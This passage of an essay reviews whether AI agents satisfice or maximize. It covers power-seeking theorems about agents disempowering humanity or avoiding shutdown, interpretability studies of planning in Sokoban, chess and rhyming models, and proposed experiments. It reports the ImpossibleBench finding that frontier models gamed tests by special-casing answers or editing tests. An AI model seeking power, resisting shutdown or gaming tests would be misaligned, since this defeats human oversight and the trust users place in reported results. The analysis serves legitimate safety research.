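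The third bias fits Turner's result, but it is much weaker than a drive to take over. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. When readers challenged his assumptions, Gallow replied that his view of rationality was standard expected utility theory, and that the natural thing to object to was his probability distribution over desires. He asked which distribution they would use instead. One weakness of his distribution is that it treats how much an agent likes one world as independent of how much it likes a very similar world, which isn't true of most goals. Dreamland relies on the same assumption.

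Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original claim. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. He also assumes that we know almost nothing about its goals, so no outcome is more likely than another to be its favorite and no pattern of preferences is impossible. In his simplest definition of power, one position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, because the extra options sometimes include one it prefers and it otherwise loses nothing.

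Survival fits this definition because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get roughly the same result as one that doesn't survive, and it also has other options.

Tarsney proves a stronger result for positions that improve the agent's options in every direction, as money or computing power might. A random agent is then practically certain to choose the more powerful position. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

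Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and for these he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions. With four outcomes, for example, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

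| Agent | Can rule one out | Can raise one to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position because it only has to avoid one disaster, whereas the hard-to-please agent needs one particular result and so prefers the second.

Tarsney doesn't discuss satisficing here, but the same agent can want power either to prevent an outcome or to bring one about, depending on its threshold for an acceptable outcome. Suppose it scores four outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and wants the best possible chance of an acceptable one. With a threshold of 2, three outcomes are acceptable, and it wants the power to rule out the fourth. With a threshold of 4, only one is acceptable, and it wants the power to bring that one about. An agent with a low threshold may still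 want power, but mostly to prevent a few bad outcomes, which could include being shut down.

### How much power the threshold requires

None of these theorems implies that an agent would go to extremes to get power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

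The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that a country may want power without wanting to obliterate its rivals, since it may also care at least a little about their people.

Satisficing matters most at this step. Suppose an agent scores plans only by how many paperclips they produce. It lacks the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank, but it could still stop searching at a plan that harms nobody if its threshold is low.

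Bostrom argues that power raises the chance of achieving almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, extra power usually promotes even a modest goal, as with Bostrom's AI that kept recounting its paperclips. But a satisficing search doesn't require a plan that promotes its goal as much as possible.

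To see how this affects the risks an agent will take, suppose its best ordinary plan has an expected utility of 0.8. It could first try to gain control of more resources, which would give it a utility of 0.95 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

| Chance of failure | Value of the attempt | Maximizer | Threshold 0.7, ordinary plan first | Threshold 0.7, attempt first | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
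| 5% | 0.90 | attempt | ordinary plan | attempt | attempt |
| 10% | 0.86 | attempt | ordinary plan | attempt | neither |
| 20% | 0.76 | ordinary plan | ordinary plan | attempt | neither |
| 30% | 0.67 | ordinary plan | ordinary plan | ordinary plan | neither |

The search with a threshold of 0.7 never makes the attempt if the ordinary plan comes up first. If the attempt comes up first, the search makes it even with a 20% chance of failure, which is too high for the maximizer. The search with a threshold of 0.9 can't accept the ordinary plan. It makes the attempt when failure is unlikely, and otherwise has to keep looking or lower its threshold.

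The stakes are highest for agents that could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer of expected utility would prefer another position to it, and coming close would be nearly as attractive. He allows for exceptions when the attempt would require great sacrifices or when the agent's prospects are already very good. The second exception is broader for a satisficing search, because its prospects only have to be good enough. He thinks the general argument may be of little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many strong agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous.

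An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when people want different toppings and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it. A satisficer that would accept many pizzas can often avoid that conflict, but one whose threshold only a single pizza can meet has as much reason as a maximizer to overrule the others.

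## What trained networks have been found to do

The risks of a learned search depend on which options it generates, how it evaluates them and when it stops. Researchers have partly answered these questions for a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network seems to keep the first workable route it completes, which is usually also the shortest. In chess and language networks, researchers have found signs of planning ahead but haven't established how the planning ends.

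### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) introduced the type of network whose internals later researchers studied. The network is model-free, meaning that nobody programmed it with a model of the game or a planning procedure. It learned from rewards alone, yet it solved considerably more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

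The version researchers have studied most has three layers and runs through them three times, or three "ticks", before each move. Its internal state carries over from one move to the next, so a plan can keep developing during play.

The network earns 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 for each box it places, and loses 0.1 for each step. Solving a four-box puzzle in 30 steps earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points, and solving it in 36 steps earns 10.4. Placing three boxes and then getting stuck until the 120-step limit earns 3 − 12 = −9. The base objective therefore rewards speed slightly and rewards finding any solution much more.

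Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes tended to form routes from boxes to targets.

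A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when choosing where to walk, and in 56% to 81% when choosing where to push a box, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

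Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder, standard puzzles. Their probe could predict over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing the represented direction of a push changed the actual push 49% of the time on average. Many of the failures occurred when the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5% of the time.

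These results are strong evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but they don't show how it chose that plan over others.

### How routes grow and compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its planned moves in 59 channels, each of which works like a map of the board. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

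The network starts by marking possible pushes next to the boxes and targets. It then extends these marks a few squares at a time into routes, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Routes tend to run straight and turn only when something blocks them. Bush and colleagues had noticed the same two-way growth and found that many routes grow at once. So unlike the generator in Simon's account, this one doesn't propose complete plans one after another.

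Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, leaving room for another route to grow. In one puzzle, a route growing back from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative values weakened the route back to an earlier junction, where a different turn led to the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

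If two routes require different pushes from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value usually wins. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, a slight early lead for one normally grew until the other disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, showed the same kinds of growth and competition. In the main network, the competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

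### The shortest route or the first to connect

The network usually pushes a box along the shortest route, and Taufeeque and colleagues found an explanation that doesn't require it to compare lengths. All routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects its box to a target before a long one does. The network then strengthens the connected route and deletes competing routes.

Suppose each route grows by one square from each end per tick. A route of 7 squares connects after four ticks and one of 13 squares after seven. The shorter route connects first without any measurement of length, as in breadth-first search.

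To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues took a puzzle with routes of 13 and 7 steps and set the network's internal state so that each route was two squares short of the target. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one had higher values when it arrived, and the network kept it and deleted the shorter one. When they instead left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network kept the shorter one.

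This suggests that the network satisfices on route length. A route is acceptable if it connects a box to a target without hitting a wall, and the network usually uses the first acceptable route it finds.

The evidence comes from a single puzzle and an internal state that the researchers set by hand. The competition between routes also resembles maximizing, since the network chooses the route with the higher value when two arrive together. That value depends partly on how straight a route is, so the network might be maximizing a quantity that has little to do with length. Nobody has worked out exactly what that quantity would be. The researchers also report that moving the agent or an obstacle slightly can change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

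The researchers nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ harmlessly from its reward. The reward favors short solutions, but the path channels don't represent length. This difference hardly mattered during training because the order in which routes connected also favored short ones. It became visible only when the researchers changed that order.

Their 2024 paper had tentatively concluded that the network does not search. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value, which describes maximizing search. The researchers could predict the network's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly from its internal activity, but they found no sign that it computed a separate value for each plan. This is some evidence against maximizing, but much weaker evidence against satisficing,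 which only requires a way to tell whether a plan works.

### What extra thinking changes

Researchers can give the network thinking steps, in which it receives the same board again and can't move. In the 2024 experiments, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The network's plans grew longer and more accurate during these steps. In puzzles that it solved only with thinking steps, the network without them had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocked another box.

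Satisficing and optimizing searches both benefit from more time if they haven't yet found a plan that works, and they differ only in what they do after finding one. This improvement therefore doesn't show which stopping rule the network uses.

Individual puzzles give mixed evidence about whether the agent satisfices or optimizes. In one, six thinking steps led the agent to a shorter solution than it had found without them. In another, they led to a longer one, because the agent started with a different box and had to backtrack. If the original plans were already complete, a search that stopped at its first workable plan should have kept them in both puzzles. A search that reliably minimized length should not have ended with a longer solution after more thinking. But the original plans may have been incomplete when the agent began to move, in which case neither puzzle is much evidence about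 what the search does after it finds a workable plan.

The network also sometimes delays starting a puzzle by walking the agent in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty puzzles, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps. When they gave the network six thinking steps before its first move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

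The agent tended to move in cycles when its plan was poor. On hard puzzles, the probe's score for predicting later pushes was about 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at similar times when the agent wasn't cycling. The score then rose about 60% faster per step during cycles than outside them. We would expect this from a network that waits until its plan is good enough before pushing anything.

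A network that weighed what it would lose by waiting against what it would be likely to gain could behave the same way, as in Stigler's account of search. One experiment is relevant, although the researchers ran it to test whether the circling was deliberate. They trained new networks that could also stand still, at a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points per step. When the penalty was smaller, the networks stood still more and circled less, but the total time they spent on both stayed about the same.

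If the networks traded off the benefit of waiting against its penalty, they should have waited more when the penalty was smaller. The result therefore fits a fixed standard somewhat better than a trade-off. This is only weak evidence, because the benefit of waiting may fall so quickly after the first few steps that the size of the penalty makes little difference.

Once a puzzle has become unsolvable, the agent circles until time runs out. A satisficing search would also keep going if it couldn't reach its fixed threshold, though any agent in an unsolvable puzzle has few other options.

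### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search. Researchers have studied the network on its own, since it plays well without the search. The version described in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It takes a position as input and assigns a probability to every legal move.

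*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found causal as well as correlational evidence that, in many tactically complex positions, the network's choice of move depends on information about later moves. The researchers studied look-ahead along one line of play but didn't test whether the network compares several lines. Their findings are therefore consistent with a network that examines one promising continuation and accepts it, or with one that examines many and takes the best.

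Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation into simpler parts and reported that it reasons in parallel. If it considers several moves at the same time, there may be no first acceptable move at which to stop. A network that reasons in parallel could still use a threshold, by checking several moves at once and then choosing among those that passed.

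Leela's training also makes it hard to classify. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the network learns to predict how the conventional search divides its visits among possible moves. If the search spends 600 of 800 visits on one move, 150 on another and 50 on a third, the network is trained to give these moves probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%. Training thus rewards it for matching the whole division, not just for identifying the best move.

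A network could learn to do this partly through look-ahead and partly through habit. According to the subtitle of the same paper, learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, finding look-ahead in a network doesn't establish that the look-ahead controls the move.

The network's stopping rule may also be trivial, because it always runs all 15 layers. Any threshold would have to operate inside those layers, for instance by preventing later ones from revising an early choice. The look-ahead experiment didn't test for such a threshold.

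### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that one of their language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, could choose a rhyme before starting the line it would end, even though the model writes only one word or part of a word at a time. In some poems, they found internal features for the rhyming word before the model had begun that line. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a word or a sound. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of their poems.

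A model might represent a rhyme early without using that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between representing the rhyme and using it. Suppose a model reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and later ends the next line with "night". If a probe can predict "night" much better from one earlier position than from others, the model's activity at that position is compatible with planning. To show that the model uses the information there, researchers must replace that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme and find that the ending changes too.

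*What's the plan?* (2026) divides the planning of a rhyming line into forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme in advance, and backward planning, in which it chooses the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested both kinds of planning in the Qwen-3 family of models. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line, which is evidence of forward planning.

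They then took the words a model had written under this influence and let it finish the line without interference. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. If the model had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the new rhyme, the original rhyme should have been harder to use. The researchers concluded that these models plan forward but not backward.

*Planning or Improvisation?* found no forward planning in smaller open models. Its researchers used 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 lines to test whether changes made to the model at the line break before the second line could alter that line's rhyme. None did, but the same changes worked when made as the model wrote the rhyming word. The researchers think planning may appear only in models above some size. That idea is hard to reconcile with the report of planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters, though the studies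 used different tests.

None of these interventions shows how a model chooses a rhyme. "Night", "light" and "sight" all rhyme with "fright", so a model could take the first that fits or compare them for meaning and rhythm. Changing the plan from "night" to a word with a different sound shows that the model uses its plan, but not how many alternatives it considered. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) is about small transformers that commit early and irrevocably. A satisficing search would commit in this way, but so would a network that used the first candidate it produced without evaluating it.

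The same paper reports that rhyme may be unusually easy to study. The researchers looked for similarly clear features in computer code and cooking and found none. They caution that models may still plan in those areas in ways this method can't detect.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Behavioral tests can show how models respond to goals with a clear point of success. But behavior alone can't reveal a stopping rule, as the delivery van example showed, or even whether a network searches, since a learned habit could produce the same actions.

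*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives language models programming tasks whose tests they can pass only by violating the instructions, so any pass counts as cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires the function to return 5 for 2 + 2. A correct function fails that test, but a model could pass it by writing a special case for 2 + 2 or, if it has access, by changing the test itself.

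The researchers found that frontier models, the most capable at the time, frequently cheated on these tasks. Stronger models generally cheated more.

Passing the tests is a good-enough goal, because a program that passes can't score any higher. The models still exploited the tests, because only an exploit could pass them. Stroebl and colleagues studied a milder version of the problem, in which correct programs could also pass.

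A model can acceptably report that the instructions and the tests conflict. In Simon's terms, it would be lowering its aspiration level or looking for another kind of option. A strong model may cheat more often because it can find exploits that a weak one can't. It may also have learned during training that passing tests earns reward however it passes them. The cheating rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

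They also don't distinguish satisficing from maximizing, since all passing programs tie for best. A goal with an upper limit would separate the two better. Suppose a model has to use a heater to keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. If it is still heating the room when it reaches 25 degrees, it is treating temperature as something to maximize.

Even this wouldn't reveal what the model was computing. It might have replaced the range with a simpler objective, such as "more heat is better", or it might have stopped following the instructions and repeated its last action. Researchers could partly distinguish these explanations by starting the room at 25 degrees. A model that maximizes heat would turn the heater up, while one that repeats its last action would have no previous action to repeat.

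### An experiment to tell the two searches apart

Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of search inside a network by offering an acceptable option early, making a better one available later, and varying how long the network computes before it acts. A satisficing search should keep the early option no matter how much time it has, while a maximizing search should switch once it has found the better one.

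The Sokoban network is well suited to this because researchers can read its plans, insert new ones and add thinking steps. The test with routes of 13 and 7 steps came close to this, but it varied the routes' head starts rather than the amount of computation.

The better route has to be better by the standard the network uses to choose between routes. That standard is evidently not length, because in that test the longer route won when both had the same distance left to go. The researchers should therefore begin by planting pairs of complete routes at the same moment and recording which one wins. If route B reliably beats route A, and the network also follows A when it is the only route available, then A is acceptable and B is better.

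Next, they would plant A alone and give B a chance to appear. They also need to know how many thinking steps the network takes to complete B. Suppose it normally takes four. With two steps, both kinds of search would still follow A, because neither would have found B. Only runs with more than four steps, such as eight or sixteen, could distinguish the two. Going far beyond sixteen would be unwise, because the network's performance starts to decline.

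A network might also keep A only because the planted values are too strong to dislodge, or it might always switch to whichever route it completed last. Two more conditions would rule out both possibilities. The table shows the route each kind of network should follow when it has plenty of time.

| Planted early | Completed later | Satisficing | Maximizing | Can't drop a planted route | Takes the latest route |
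|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Better | early | later | early | later |
| Blocked by a wall | Acceptable | later | later | early | later |
| Better | Acceptable | early | early | early | later |

Each column has a different pattern, so the three conditions together can distinguish all four explanations.

Since the routes compete, the network may suppress B once A connects, before B is complete. That would count as satisficing, because the network would have stopped developing alternatives. But researchers should also insert a finished copy of B after A has connected. If the network then switches to B, it can still compare complete routes and had only failed to finish B itself. If it keeps A, it has stopped comparing as well.

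They could also look for a threshold by making A gradually worse while leaving B unchanged, then repeating the process with a different B. A satisficing search should abandon A at the same point each time, when A falls below the threshold, whereas a maximizing search should abandon A once it is worse than B.

The outcome isn't obvious from the existing evidence. The network tends to delete rival routes, which suggests that it would keep A. But in the 2024 experiments, when researchers forced the agent to follow a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. However, the researchers had altered only part of the plan each time, so the network's other activity may still have favored its original route.

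A similar test might work for rhymes in language models large enough to plan them. Researchers could strengthen one suitable rhyme at the end of the first line and a better one partway through the second, again using direct contests to find out which the model favors. Moving the second intervention earlier or later would change how much computation remains before the model writes the rhyme. In place of the blocked route, researchers could plant a word that doesn't rhyme, to check that the model can abandon a planted word that doesn't work.
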